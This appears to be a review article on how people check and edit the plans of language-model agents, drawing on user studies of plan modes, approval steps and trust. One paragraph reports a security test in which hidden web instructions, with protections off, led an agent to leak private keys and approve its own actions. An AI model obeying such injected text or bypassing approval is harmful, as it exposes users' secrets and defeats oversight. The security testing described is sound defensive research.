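# Human verification and control over plans and constraints generated by language models

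## What does a person check before a language model's plan runs?

A language model on its own produces text. With tools such as a browser, a calendar or a payment service, it becomes an *agent* that can also take actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from the company behind the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. For instance, an agent asked to file the receipts from a business trip might read each photo, categorise the expense and submit it, then stop at a hotel bill over the nightly cap and ask whether it may look up the company's expense policy.

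Many products make an agent wait for approval because it can spend money or delete files. A *review step* is any point where a person can inspect, edit, approve or reject a plan, a rule or an action before it takes effect.

### From a request to an outcome

Suppose a user in Amsterdam asks an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon and a hotel, for a workshop on 11 and 12 March, at no more than €600 in all. The agent replies with a *plan*, an ordered list of steps that it proposes to carry out:

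1. Search for return flights from Amsterdam to Lisbon, out on 11 March and back on 13 March.
2. Search for Lisbon hotels for the nights of 11 and 12 March.
3. Choose the cheapest flight and hotel that together meet the constraints.
4. Book both and charge the user's saved card.

A *constraint* is a condition that a plan or action must satisfy, whether in plain language, code or logic. The agent lists three:

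- Flight and hotel together cost no more than €600.
- The outbound flight leaves on 11 March and the return flight on 13 March.
- The hotel is within two kilometres of the workshop.

Only the price limit comes directly from the request. The agent supplied the travel dates and the two kilometres itself, and it got the departure date wrong. The workshop opens at nine in the morning on 11 March, but the first flight that day lands at noon, so the user needed to fly on the 10th. The user could miss this error because the plan is internally consistent and the date on the screen is one they typed.

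If the user accepts, the agent turns the steps into tool calls. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied agents that write the whole plan first and then convert it into a sequence of actions, each using one tool. A tool call names an operation and fills in its arguments. Step 4 might become a call to a hotel service with a hotel identifier, check-in and check-out dates, a number of guests and a rate type. Most of these values are not in the plan. The outcome depends on the calls, which book the seat and the room and charge the card.

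Errors can enter at either end of this process. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides notation that helps to distinguish them. Let *P* be all the plans that respect the fixed parts of a request, such as the destination, and let *C* be the specification, the list of conditions that the agent draws from the request. The agent searches only the set *S(C)* = {*p* ∈ *P* : *p* satisfies *C*}, which is rarely the same as *A*, the set of plans the user would accept. A hotel three kilometres from the workshop is outside *S(C)*. This is a technical error, which a program can detect by comparing the booking with the constraints. The flight on 11 March is in *S(C)* but not in *A*. This is an error of intent, and comparing the plan with its own constraints will not reveal it. The specification can also exclude plans the user would accept.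 An excellent hotel at 2.2 kilometres and half the price is in *A* but not in *S(C)*, so the user never sees it.

### Four points at which a person can step in

A "human in the loop" can have several different roles. In their review of research on agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that a person may approve a plan, confirm a transaction or inspect a finished product, and that each role shows the person different information and makes different demands on their time and attention. Four such roles matter for the trip to Lisbon.

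Before any trip is planned, the user can set a *standing rule*, which allows, blocks or sends to the user every later action of a given kind. Anthropic describes such settings in its own products, where a user might always let the agent read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. A rule that blocks any booking which takes the total above €600 works even while the user is asleep. It won't catch a wrong date, because a seat on the wrong morning costs about the same as a seat on the right one. The user also has to foresee what the rules need to cover. Zhu and Cai point out that the instruction "Handle my travel" leaves open the spending ceiling, the acceptable airports, whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket, and who may see identity documents. They want a separate layer of software to turn such instructions into enforceable limits on named resources, operations,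 sums and times.

Plan review comes next, often through a *plan mode*, in which an agent may read and propose but may not change anything until the user accepts its plan. The user sees the four steps and three constraints above, including the date, and can correct them with a few keystrokes before anyone has paid for anything. The plan doesn't show the hotel's name, price or cancellation terms, because the agent has not yet searched. Zhu and Cai point out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level argument error. For example, the approved plan would not show that the agent later booked a non-refundable rate or a room for two guests.

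When users approve each action separately, they see its arguments, such as a request to pay €214 for two nights at a named hotel, with check-in on 11 March and no refunds. But it is harder for them to judge the plan as a whole. The request to pay for the flight arrives by itself, and the user can't yet tell whether the trip will stay under €600 because that depends on a later request. The payment requests may also come after many harmless searches. Zhu and Cai warn that an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Anthropic gives a similar reason for adding a plan mode to its coding tool, saying that users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts when a task takes dozens of actions.

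Finally, the user can inspect the result. A ticket and a receipt are better evidence than any plan because they record the dates and sums the agent actually used. Checking at this point may be fine for a draft itinerary or for code that a programmer can roll back, but it is too late for a non-refundable room. When an agent does something irreversible before it asks the user, Zhu and Cai call the exchange "notification rather than control". Inspecting a result is therefore not a review step in the sense above.

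These checks all take time and effort, but how much varies a great deal within a single plan. The user can check the date by opening the workshop programme, but would have to repeat the search to check whether the agent found the cheapest pair of flight and hotel.

### Control, trust and reliance

*Perceived control* is how far a person feels able to determine what a system does. Psychologists have long distinguished it from actual control, which is how far the person does determine it. *A Guide to Constructs of Control* (Skinner, 1996) sorted more than 100 terms from the literature partly by whether they refer to objective control, subjective control or experiences of control. The encyclopedia entry *Control, Perceived* divides the subjective side into contingency, the belief that the outcome is controllable, and competence, the belief that one has the skill to bring it about. The user who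 reads the Lisbon plan may be wrong about both. They may believe that accepting the plan settles which room they get, although the agent will choose the rate later, and that they would notice a bad date, although they have not looked up the opening time.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, one that passed the automatic checks provided. The researchers distinguished perceived oversight (how confident and thorough participants rated themselves), behavioural oversight (reading the code, running tests, questioning the agent) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect). Participants missed 43 of 71 silent defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness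 were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Participants reviewed finished code, so the figures cannot be assumed to apply to plans, but they show why self-reported confidence is a poor measure of control.

A good outcome does not guarantee that users feel in control. In the survey of chatbot users in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), average satisfaction was 4.22 out of 5 and average perceived control was 3.33, with only a moderate correlation between them.

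Trust and reliance also need to be distinguished. The standard account is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that covers aircraft, ships and factories. They define *trust* as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Reliance* is behaviour, which for a plan means accepting, changing or rejecting what the system proposes. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape actions, but workload, self-confidence, lack of time and other factors can also affect what a person does. Trust therefore guides reliance but doesn't determine it. A user may trust the Lisbon plan completely and still reject it because their employer requires them to use its own booking site. Another may distrust the plan but accept it because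 the fare expires in ten minutes.

*Over-reliance* means accepting a proposal that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting one that is right. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse, and describe cases where each did harm. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit. A reviewer's *catch rate*, the share of flawed or dangerous proposals that they stop, measures only over-reliance, so a reviewer who rejects every plan, including the good ones, has a perfect catch rate.

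The goal is *calibrated trust*, trust that matches the facts. Lee and See compare a person's trust with what the automation can do in general. They call it overtrust when trust exceeds capability and distrust when it falls short. They add that trust can be more or less specific to a function. For example, a user might sensibly trust an agent to add up prices but not to infer travel dates. Studies of plan review usually apply the idea to single proposals, so that calibrated trust means trusting the correct plan and distrusting the wrong one, and some of them turn this into a score. The two standards can give different results for the same plan, because an agent that gets 95 plans in 100 right deserves a good deal of trust, but the Lisbon plan may be one of the other five.

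Trusting a planner is different from judging its plans accurately, so researchers have to measure the two separately. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to rate their trust in several planners and to accept or reject each planner's plans for a robot. When participants could ask the language model to revise its plan, their trust was somewhat higher and their judgements somewhat less accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with so few participants the result is only weak evidence.

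In the Amsterdam example, a user can feel in control and trust the plan, yet miss an error they could have fixed. They relax the two-kilometre limit to three, and feel in control because the plan changes at once. They trust the plan because it shows the right city and price limit. They accept it without changing the date, and on 11 March they land three hours after the workshop has begun.

### Why planning researchers wanted a checker

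Part of the case for a review step comes from a dispute about whether language models could plan at all. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested models such as GPT-3 in simple domains where people plan easily. The models planned very poorly on their own, but a conventional planning program could quickly repair their drafts. People who had a model's help also planned slightly more accurately than people who didn't.

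*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that on average only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal. On graph-colouring puzzles, GPT-4 was no better at verifying solutions than at producing them, and letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse because it failed to recognise correct answers it had already found. The paper proposes *LLM-Modulo*, in which the model drafts a plan and other programs, called critics, check it. Some critics test hard requirements such as budget and timing, while others assess style. Software combines their objections into a new prompt and the model tries again. The system releases a plan only when every critic of a hard requirement accepts it. With a plan validator called VAL as the critic, success in a block-stacking domain rose to 82% within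 15 rounds. On a travel-planning benchmark, where GPT-3.5 Turbo had reached 0.7% with the best existing methods, automated critics improved performance about sixfold.

This design gives people a different role from the one they have in current products. Experts help build the critics' model of the domain, and users help complete the specification. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately kept people out of the inner loop of drafting and correcting plans. They thought the work would take an infeasible amount of human time, and they feared a Clever Hans effect, in which a person who keeps prompting until the plan is right may be doing the planning. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's cues. A year later, he and colleagues proposed that a human could act as the "sound planner". In planning research, a checker is *sound* if it never passes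 a plan that breaks the rules of the written model, and no one can guarantee that a tired traveller will meet that standard.

The earlier evidence about models' planning ability is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly generated tasks of the kind used in planning competitions, while the best conventional planner solved 234. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, unaided, averaged about 97% on four datasets from PlanBench, the test suite behind much of the early pessimism. A model's plan still comes with no guarantee, so Corrêa and colleagues checked every one with VAL.

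Better planning does not remove errors of intent. VAL, or any critic working from the three constraints, would pass the Lisbon plan. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on a travel benchmark with 533 solvable tasks. The strongest, GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible plan on 46.2% of them. Among the tasks to which each kind of requirement applied, it met travellers' unstated needs on only 46.3% and every other kind of requirement on at least 86.7%. The benchmark derives unstated needs by looking up the facilities required by fixed profiles, such as "elderly travelers", and real travellers are less uniform. But interviews with travellers and travel agents in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) support this result. Human travel agents infer what clients leave out and question what seems unrealistic, and participants found that AI planners did neither.

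The user could not have supplied some of the missing information in advance. Zhang and colleagues built travel tasks in which a simulated user would accept a trade-off that the request ruled out, such as a lower restaurant rating for much cheaper meals. A planning model produced an acceptable plan 12% of the time from the original request, and 55% of the time when that trade-off was added to the specification. The researchers kept only tasks with such a trade-off, so the figures measure the effect of leaving it out, not how often that happens. They also found that, with the same model and the same limit on user feedback, showing the user concrete plans identified the set of acceptable plans better than asking about preferences. The difference was 9.7 points on a 100-point scale that combines how many acceptable plans a specification allows and how many unacceptable ones it excludes. For the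 traveller to Lisbon, a sample itinerary with a noon arrival printed beside the date would probably help more than a question about preferred travel days.

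## How do current tools let people inspect and change a plan?

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have plan modes. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how these work when a programmer asks for a new feature, such as an extra panel on a screen. The agent reads the related files to see where the panel belongs and how the neighbouring ones work, and runs terminal commands to trace how data reaches the screen. It then drafts a plan that lists the files it intends to modify and the changes it intends to make. The programmer can question an assumption or correct a requirement, and the agent redrafts the plan. They can repeat this until the programmer accepts the plan.

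Some agents ask questions before they draft anything. In Magentic-UI, an open-source agent from Microsoft Research that browses the web, runs code and handles files, the lead model first checks whether a request is clear and asks the user a question if it isn't (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). This only helps with gaps that the model detects, and nothing would have prompted the agent in the Lisbon example to ask about the departure date.

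Current coding agents let programmers inspect a plan and request revisions, and Felder and colleagues report that some also allow direct editing. The plan is usually a long chat message, so a programmer who objects to one step has to describe which step they mean, then reread the new version to check whether the agent addressed the objection. Other tools, such as GitHub Spec Kit and Kiro, split the plan into a specification, a technical plan and a task list, and the programmer reviews each document before the agent writes the next.

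### What happens to an edit

Felder and colleagues describe a plan as a detailed prompt derived from the user's original request. When a user edits the plan, they change text that a model will later read but does not have to obey.

In Magentic-UI, a plan is a list of steps, each with a title, a description and the name of the sub-agent that should carry it out. The user can edit the plan, for example by changing the outbound flight from 11 to 10 March, and then press "Accept Plan". From then on, the lead model, the Orchestrator, rereads the request and the plan at every round and answers the same questions: whether the plan needs replacing, whether the current step is complete, which sub-agent should act next and what its instruction should be. Ordinary code acts on these answers by moving to the next step, passing on the instruction or asking the user to approve a new plan. The sub-agent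 that browses the web is also a language model, and it decides what to click.

The new date passes through two models before it reaches the airline's website, and nothing in the loop compares the ticket with the plan. Mozannar and colleagues found that sub-agents often did more in a step than the step's description covered. The researchers wrote plans in plain sentences because users can easily read and edit them. A Python program would be more flexible but harder for users to understand.

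Software enforces some changes. Magentic-UI's code does not begin the task until the user accepts the plan. In tools where software runs the steps one by one, the software does not run a deleted step, and assigning a step to the user makes the agent stop and wait. If a user wants to be sure of seeing the fare before paying, a step that stops the agent is more reliable than an instruction to be careful.

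### Four ways to change a plan

The Lisbon plan can illustrate the main ways of making a change.

| Kind of change | Example | How the new plan is made |
|---|---|---|
| General feedback | Typing "I need to arrive the evening before" in the chat | A model rewrites the whole plan |
| Feedback on selected steps | Attaching the same comment to step 1 | A model rewrites step 1 and software keeps the rest |
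| Direct editing | Typing "10 March" over "11 March" in step 1 | Software saves the user's wording |
| Structural editing | Splitting step 4 into one step for the flight and one for the hotel | Software rearranges the steps, sometimes with a model drafting the new ones |

Editing one step directly can leave later steps inconsistent with it. If the user changes only the date in step 1, step 2 still searches for a hotel for the nights of 11 and 12 March, and the traveller has no hotel for the night of the 10th. If the user gives general feedback instead, the model can correct both steps, but it may also alter steps that the user was happy with.

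He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, compared these methods with a prototype called AMBIPOM. It shows a plan as a graph whose boxes are subtasks and whose arrows show which results feed into which later subtasks. Let *p* be the current plan, *s* the part the user has selected, *f* the user's written feedback and *e* an edit made by hand. The new plan *p′* is then:

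- *p′* = planner(*p*, *f*) for general feedback
- *p′* = planner(*s*, *f*) ⊕ (*p* \ *s*) for feedback on selected steps, where ⊕ joins the revised part to the unchanged remainder
- *p′* = apply(*p*, *e*) for an edit made by hand, which involves no model

AMBIPOM also has buttons that merge several steps into one or split one step into several. The user can do this by hand or let a model draft the result.

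The user study had thirteen participants from one US industrial research lab, most of whom used language models constantly. Each used two versions of the tool, in an order balanced across participants. The basic version supported general feedback and simple edits to the graph. The full version added feedback on selected steps and the merge and split functions. With each version, participants answered four questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born. They started from a plan that could contain errors and had to revise and run it to get an answer.

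The extra functions did not improve the results. Participants answered 71.2% of the questions correctly with the basic version and 63.5% with the full one, a difference of four questions out of 52. The plans scored 2.90 and 2.81 out of 3, respectively, for including the essential steps, and the average time per question was just over eight minutes with both versions. The sample was small and He and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the results are weak evidence that either version produces better plans.

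On seven-point scales, users of the basic version rated editing by hand 6.4 for matching what they intended, compared with 5.6 for general feedback. Editing by hand took somewhat more mental effort, at 4.4 against 4.0. One participant compared asking for a whole new plan to "rolling a dice". Participants rated the automatic merge and split as the easiest functions in the full version. Five chose these as their favourite method overall, four chose general feedback and four chose feedback on selected steps. Nobody chose editing by hand, although people often used it to repair details after a model had rewritten something.

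Ten of the 13 participants preferred to clean up the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early to see what would fail. In 169 of the 178 written feedback messages, participants told the model exactly what to change, as in "split this node". In the other nine, they described a problem and left the solution to the model. Participants had largely worked out the repairs themselves, which people who know less about the task may not be able to do.

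He and colleagues also tested how well a model carries out feedback when there is no user to correct it. They took 200 sound plans, damaged them to create 1,150 test cases, and gave the model instructions for restoring each one. On the arithmetic problems, where they could run the repaired plans, general feedback led to a correct answer 84% of the time, compared with 54.5% for feedback on selected steps. Feedback on selected steps did slightly better than general feedback when a step only needed rewording (90% against 86%), but much worse when the plan needed an additional step (12.8% against 86%).

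One reason is that AMBIPOM gave its model only the selected steps and their connections to the rest of the plan. Providing the whole plan raised the success rate for adding a step to 37.8%, still far below the rate with general feedback. The advantage of selecting steps was that everything outside the selection stayed the same, whereas general feedback changed up to about 3% of the other steps, depending on the type of repair.

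AMBIPOM's planner was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes when they write a plan, and probably also when they revise one. On the 200 benchmark questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software could not read, while GPT-5-mini produced five faulty plans. But a better model cannot correct the Lisbon hotel dates if the tool shows it only the flight step.

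### Planning with the user and approving risky actions

Mozannar and colleagues give four reasons for involving the user before Magentic-UI starts a task. A plan can expose a misunderstanding before the agent spends minutes or hours on the wrong job. The user may also know something about how to do the task, such as that their laptop's charger is officially sold only on the manufacturer's website. In some fields, the user may be better at planning than the agent. Finally, someone who has seen the plan may not need to watch the work as closely.

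The last reason holds only if the plan covers the risky moments. It often cannot, so Magentic-UI has a second check called ActionGuard. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, possibly or never irreversible. The user must approve actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, but the agent can scroll without asking because scrolling is never irreversible. Clicking a button could do anything from opening a menu to paying for a flight, so a separate language model checks each proposed click and determines whether to ask the user.

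The researchers first evaluated Magentic-UI with simulated users, on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web browsing, reading files and running code. Running on GPT-4o without a user, the system answered 30.3% correctly. With a simulated user that had extra information about each question, including a plan written by a person, it answered 51.9% correctly. With a simulated user that had no such information but ran on a stronger model, it answered 42.6% correctly.

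These gains do not measure the value of plan review alone, because the simulated user could also help when the agent got stuck and supply an answer when the agent had none. In the version with extra information, the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. It was also a language model, so the results don't reflect the boredom or skimming that can affect human reviewers.

Twelve people then tried the system for an hour, running three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They gave it 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five said they would like to use it frequently. Participants often edited plans before accepting them, usually to add personal preferences, and several found this easy. Five thought the plans were wordy or packed too much into one step. Three complained that the agent had not adopted their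 changes. One said it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

Participants also disagreed about when the agent should ask for approval. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, whereas others preferred more approvals than were strictly needed. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no that would let them change the plan at that point. With such an option, the Lisbon traveller could answer a request to pay for a non-refundable room with "find one I can cancel".

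Magentic-UI did better in a security test. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios that used a request, a fake pop-up or hidden text on a web page to try to make the agent do something harmful. None succeeded against the standard version. With the protections off, hidden instructions could make the agent send out private security keys and even log in to its own interface to approve its own actions. The protections included human approval, isolated software environments and a browser without the user's passwords, so the test does not show how much human approval contributed.

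### Sharing the steps and repairing a plan midway

A single approval at the start works badly when nobody knows yet what the later steps should be. A researcher looking for papers on a new topic may need to see the first results before deciding what to search for next. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this kind of work. The user highlights a question in a document and chooses one of several proposed plans, which then appears as an editable list. A switch beside each step assigns it to the agent or to the user. The agent can run through its steps without pausing or stop after each one, and it always stops at any step assigned to the user.

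The user can also correct the result of a step, for instance by removing irrelevant papers, before the agent uses it in the next step. If an edit makes the later steps incoherent, Cocoa replaces them. A travel-planning agent could similarly update the hotel dates when the user changes the flight. Replacing steps also gives the user more to check, and some Cocoa users wanted to keep the old steps because the results were still useful.

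Sixteen researchers in computer science and related fields compared Cocoa with a chat interface to the same GPT-4o agent, using open questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for chat, a statistically significant difference. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness of the results did not differ significantly. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps completed and changed who was responsible for 15. Because the chat interface had no editable plan, the study cannot separate the effect of editing the plan from that of correcting results along the way.

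In the laboratory study of Cocoa, most participants gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. Seven of them then used the tool in their own work for a week and kept more steps for themselves, such as strategic decisions, close reading and developing arguments. One often kept the last step, which concerned the project's main new idea, saying "I don't trust the agent" with something nobody had done before. These seven were volunteers who already knew the tool, but the change suggests short laboratory sessions may underestimate how much work people want to keep.

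Plans also need repair when an agent operates ordinary software through the screen, where it can click the wrong menu or get stuck behind a dialog box. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen et al., 2026) presents a system that separates completed steps from remaining ones. A correction can change only the remaining steps, so the agent does not start over. The user can edit those steps, write a comment or draw on a screenshot to show which button they mean. Plover then displays the revised plan beside the current one and waits for approval. It also proposes a repair on its own when it detects that the agent is repeating actions and the screen is not changing.

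Venkatesan and colleagues tested Plover on 38 tasks that an earlier agent had reportedly failed. Working alone, Plover completed 12 and fell short on 26. When the researchers repeated those 26 with a person intervening about twice per task, 17 succeeded completely and six partly. The person was the paper's first author, so the researchers present the result as an upper bound on what such repairs can achieve. They did not repeat the 26 tasks without help, and Plover's 12 unaided successes suggest that it might have completed some of them on another try. In two of the three tasks that still failed, the agent had gone off course after an error in the plan itself, and small corrections later on could not fix the problem.

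### From an approved plan to merged code

The software company Atlassian built a system called HULA into Jira, its product for tracking tasks. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit et al., 2024) describes how it works. An engineer selects a task, and a planning model proposes a list of files to change. The engineer can correct this list before the model writes a plan for each file. They can then edit the plan directly, or add instructions and ask for a new one. After the engineer approves the plan, a second model writes the code, which the engineer reviews and can send back for changes. If satisfied, the engineer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the code to the shared project, and colleagues review it.

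Atlassian's engineers used HULA on 663 tasks:

| Stage | Tasks | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| An engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| An engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| The team merged the code | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved 82% of the plans, but only about one approved plan in eight led to merged code. The largest drop came after the engineers had seen the code, when they took only a quarter of the tasks forward. Some good plans may have led to poor code. Engineers may also have approved plans they were unsure about, since approval committed them only to looking at the code.

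Other results from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues suggest that the plans had weaknesses. Only 41% of the engineers who answered a survey agreed that the plan accurately matched the task description. In a separate test on 369 completed Atlassian tasks, without human corrections, the planning model found on average 30% of the files that needed changing, compared with 86% on a public benchmark of open-source projects. Atlassian's task descriptions tended to be much shorter, so the model had less to work from. Engineers using HULA could add missing files before they approved a plan, but only if they already knew which ones were missing.

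Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports about 900 merged pull requests in total. For comparison, the company's engineers submitted more than 950,000 pull requests in 2024.

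## Does being able to edit a plan make people feel in control?

The oldest evidence here comes from forecasting. People often abandon a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when its mistakes are smaller than their own. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts.

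### Adjusting a forecast

In the first experiment, 288 people estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a standardised maths test. They saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers also offered a statistical model that used the same facts, and told everyone that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group saw the model's estimates and could use them freely. The other groups had to choose in advance between their own estimates and the model's, and differed in how far they could change the model's estimates if they chose them. A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted change.

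| Permitted change to the model's estimates | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| None | 32% |
| Any change, to 10 of the 20 estimates | 73% |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% |
| *Second experiment* | |
| None | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% |

An adjustment of two percentiles is small. Someone who used it perfectly on every student could only reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles to 15.5. On average, participants changed the estimates by less than they were allowed to, by 1.33 percentiles when the limit was two and by 5 when it was ten.

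Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more. They inferred this from participants' choices and did not ask how much control participants felt. A limit of ten did not attract more people than a limit of two, which suggests that participants were not simply expecting to correct the model's worst errors. The effect also occurred with human estimates. In a supplementary study, letting participants adjust the estimates by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose another person's estimates from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

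In the third experiment, 818 people first made ten estimates using a method the researchers assigned. Those who could adjust the model's estimates were more satisfied with the process than those who had to accept them, and people who could adjust them by at most ten percentiles were about as satisfied as people who could adjust them freely. The adjustments did not improve accuracy, and people who had to accept the model's estimates made smaller errors than those who could change them freely.

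Permission to adjust improved results in the first two experiments because it led people to use a model that performed better than they did. If the model had been worse than they were, the same permission would have led them to over-rely on it. An edit button could likewise make people more willing to accept a plan, whether or not the plan is good.

Being able to edit a plan could also make people more willing to accept the next one unchanged. When participants in the third experiment chose a method for a second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had not. Part of this gap may instead exist because people who had to accept the model's estimates made none of their own, so they never learned how badly they would have done.

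The main result has held up in a different task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a model whose average error was about 80 bikes. Only 51.1% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with 73.9% when they could shift each prediction by up to 50 bikes. About half the participants also saw graphs of how the model used each factor, such as temperature or time of day, but the graphs did not significantly affect their choice. Some adjustments were useful here, as 67 of the 68 people who beat the model had seen its predictions.

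A forecast is much simpler to change than a plan. When a participant replaces the model's forecast of 60 with 62, the forecast becomes 62, but an edited plan is still only an instruction to a language model.

### A plan mode for spreadsheets

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied plans directly in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*. The researchers, all at Microsoft, built a plan mode for an Excel agent and watched 24 people use it in February 2026. The participants used spreadsheets regularly and had tried AI tools before, but almost none had used an agent in a spreadsheet.

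In Plan Mode, the agent asked clarifying questions in the chat and then displayed a plan of up to seven steps, each one sentence long. Users could add, delete, reorder or reword steps, ask for changes in the chat, or run only the first few steps. The agent started work when they pressed a button. In Act Mode, the comparison, an agent running on the same language model started work immediately. Each participant did one task in each mode, with the order balanced across participants. Some made a personal budget and a schedule, while others searched large datasets for a holiday and a film.

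Only two of the 24 participants edited the plan directly, and ten changed the first plan by any means, including the chat. Six used the button for running part of the plan. Yet 14 praised being able to edit or rearrange steps as a way to control or steer the agent. One said that if something was missing, "I can add to my game plan".

Participants edited less than in the Cocoa study, where researchers planned work on their own projects. People may edit more when they know the subject well and the result affects them.

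After both tasks, participants said which mode better fitted each of a series of statements. They preferred Plan Mode on almost all of them, including those about communicating what they wanted and steering the tool towards their goals. They more often described Act Mode as steering them towards its own goals. Plan Mode's main drawback was that it drew more of their attention to the tool.

The preference was strong among people who made budgets and schedules. Those who searched for holidays and films were neutral or leaned towards Act Mode on several points, including how well they could steer it. Seven participants liked Act Mode because they could refine the work more easily or quickly as they went. "You can just change your mind on the fly," one said. These people seem to have felt in control because they were changing a spreadsheet they could see rather than a description of a future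 one.

The finished spreadsheets were similar. The median budget had 9 distinct features in Plan Mode and 10.5 in Act Mode, and participants who searched the datasets used about the same number of columns in both. Kumar and colleagues compared what the spreadsheets contained, so the comparison would not reveal a wrong formula. Participants took longer in Plan Mode (10.4 minutes compared with 8.8) but spent fewer turns refining the result.

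One reason for caution about the preference for Plan Mode is that the tutorials differed. Before participants used Plan Mode, the researcher demonstrated the plan display and its controls. The tutorial for Act Mode, a familiar chat window, included no such demonstration. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected people's perceptions. Anyone who praised the ability to rearrange steps did so in front of the researcher who had recently demonstrated it.

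The answers also depended on how the questions were asked. People expressed a preference when asked which mode was better, but gave nearly identical answers when asked to describe each spreadsheet separately. 22 people were very satisfied with their Plan Mode spreadsheet and 23 with their Act Mode one, while 16 felt creatively responsible for the Plan Mode spreadsheet and 14 for the Act Mode one. The researchers suggest that tasks of about 15 minutes may have been too short to show larger differences.

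### Did the questions matter more than the editing?

The agent in Plan Mode asked 99 clarifying questions, and participants answered 88 of them. Kumar and colleagues counted each requirement a participant expressed, such as a category of spending or a particular chart, and recorded what prompted it.

| When participants expressed a requirement | Plan Mode (average per person) | Act Mode (average per person) |
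|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| In answer to a question | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| After seeing the plan | 0.7 | not applicable |
| After seeing changes to the spreadsheet | 1.3 | 3.1 |

By this count, people stated almost six times as many requirements in response to the questions as in response to the plan. The questions mostly affected when people stated their requirements. The number of new requirements was practically the same in both modes (6.5 and 6.4), but in Act Mode more of them came after the agent had built something.

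The questions are therefore a more likely reason people preferred Plan Mode than the edits, which few people made. But everyone who used Plan Mode had both the questions and the editable plan, so the study can't separate their effects. Comparing a version that has only the questions with one that has only the editable plan would do so.

A small study at Google DeepMind also suggests that being asked questions helps people feel in control. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, built a tool for making images, stories and videos that lets users correct its assumptions before it produces anything. It asks multiple-choice questions and shows its interpretation of the request as an editable graph. Eight people from the researchers' own institution tried it for half an hour. The questions were the only feature that all eight rated as giving them more agency than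 their usual AI tools. Four said the graph gave them more agency, and two said it gave them less. However, when participants rated each feature's effect on their agency from 1 to 5, the graph averaged 3.75 and the questions 3.66. With so few participants and no control group, the study can only suggest what to test next.

Questions can also steer people. After choosing from the tool's options at every step, one of the eight felt no ownership of the result and no longer knew whether it was "what I wanted in the first place". Kumar and colleagues raise a similar concern about their participants, who answered most of the questions and mostly left the plan alone. The agent chose which questions to ask, and that choice may have shaped the spreadsheet more than the users realised.

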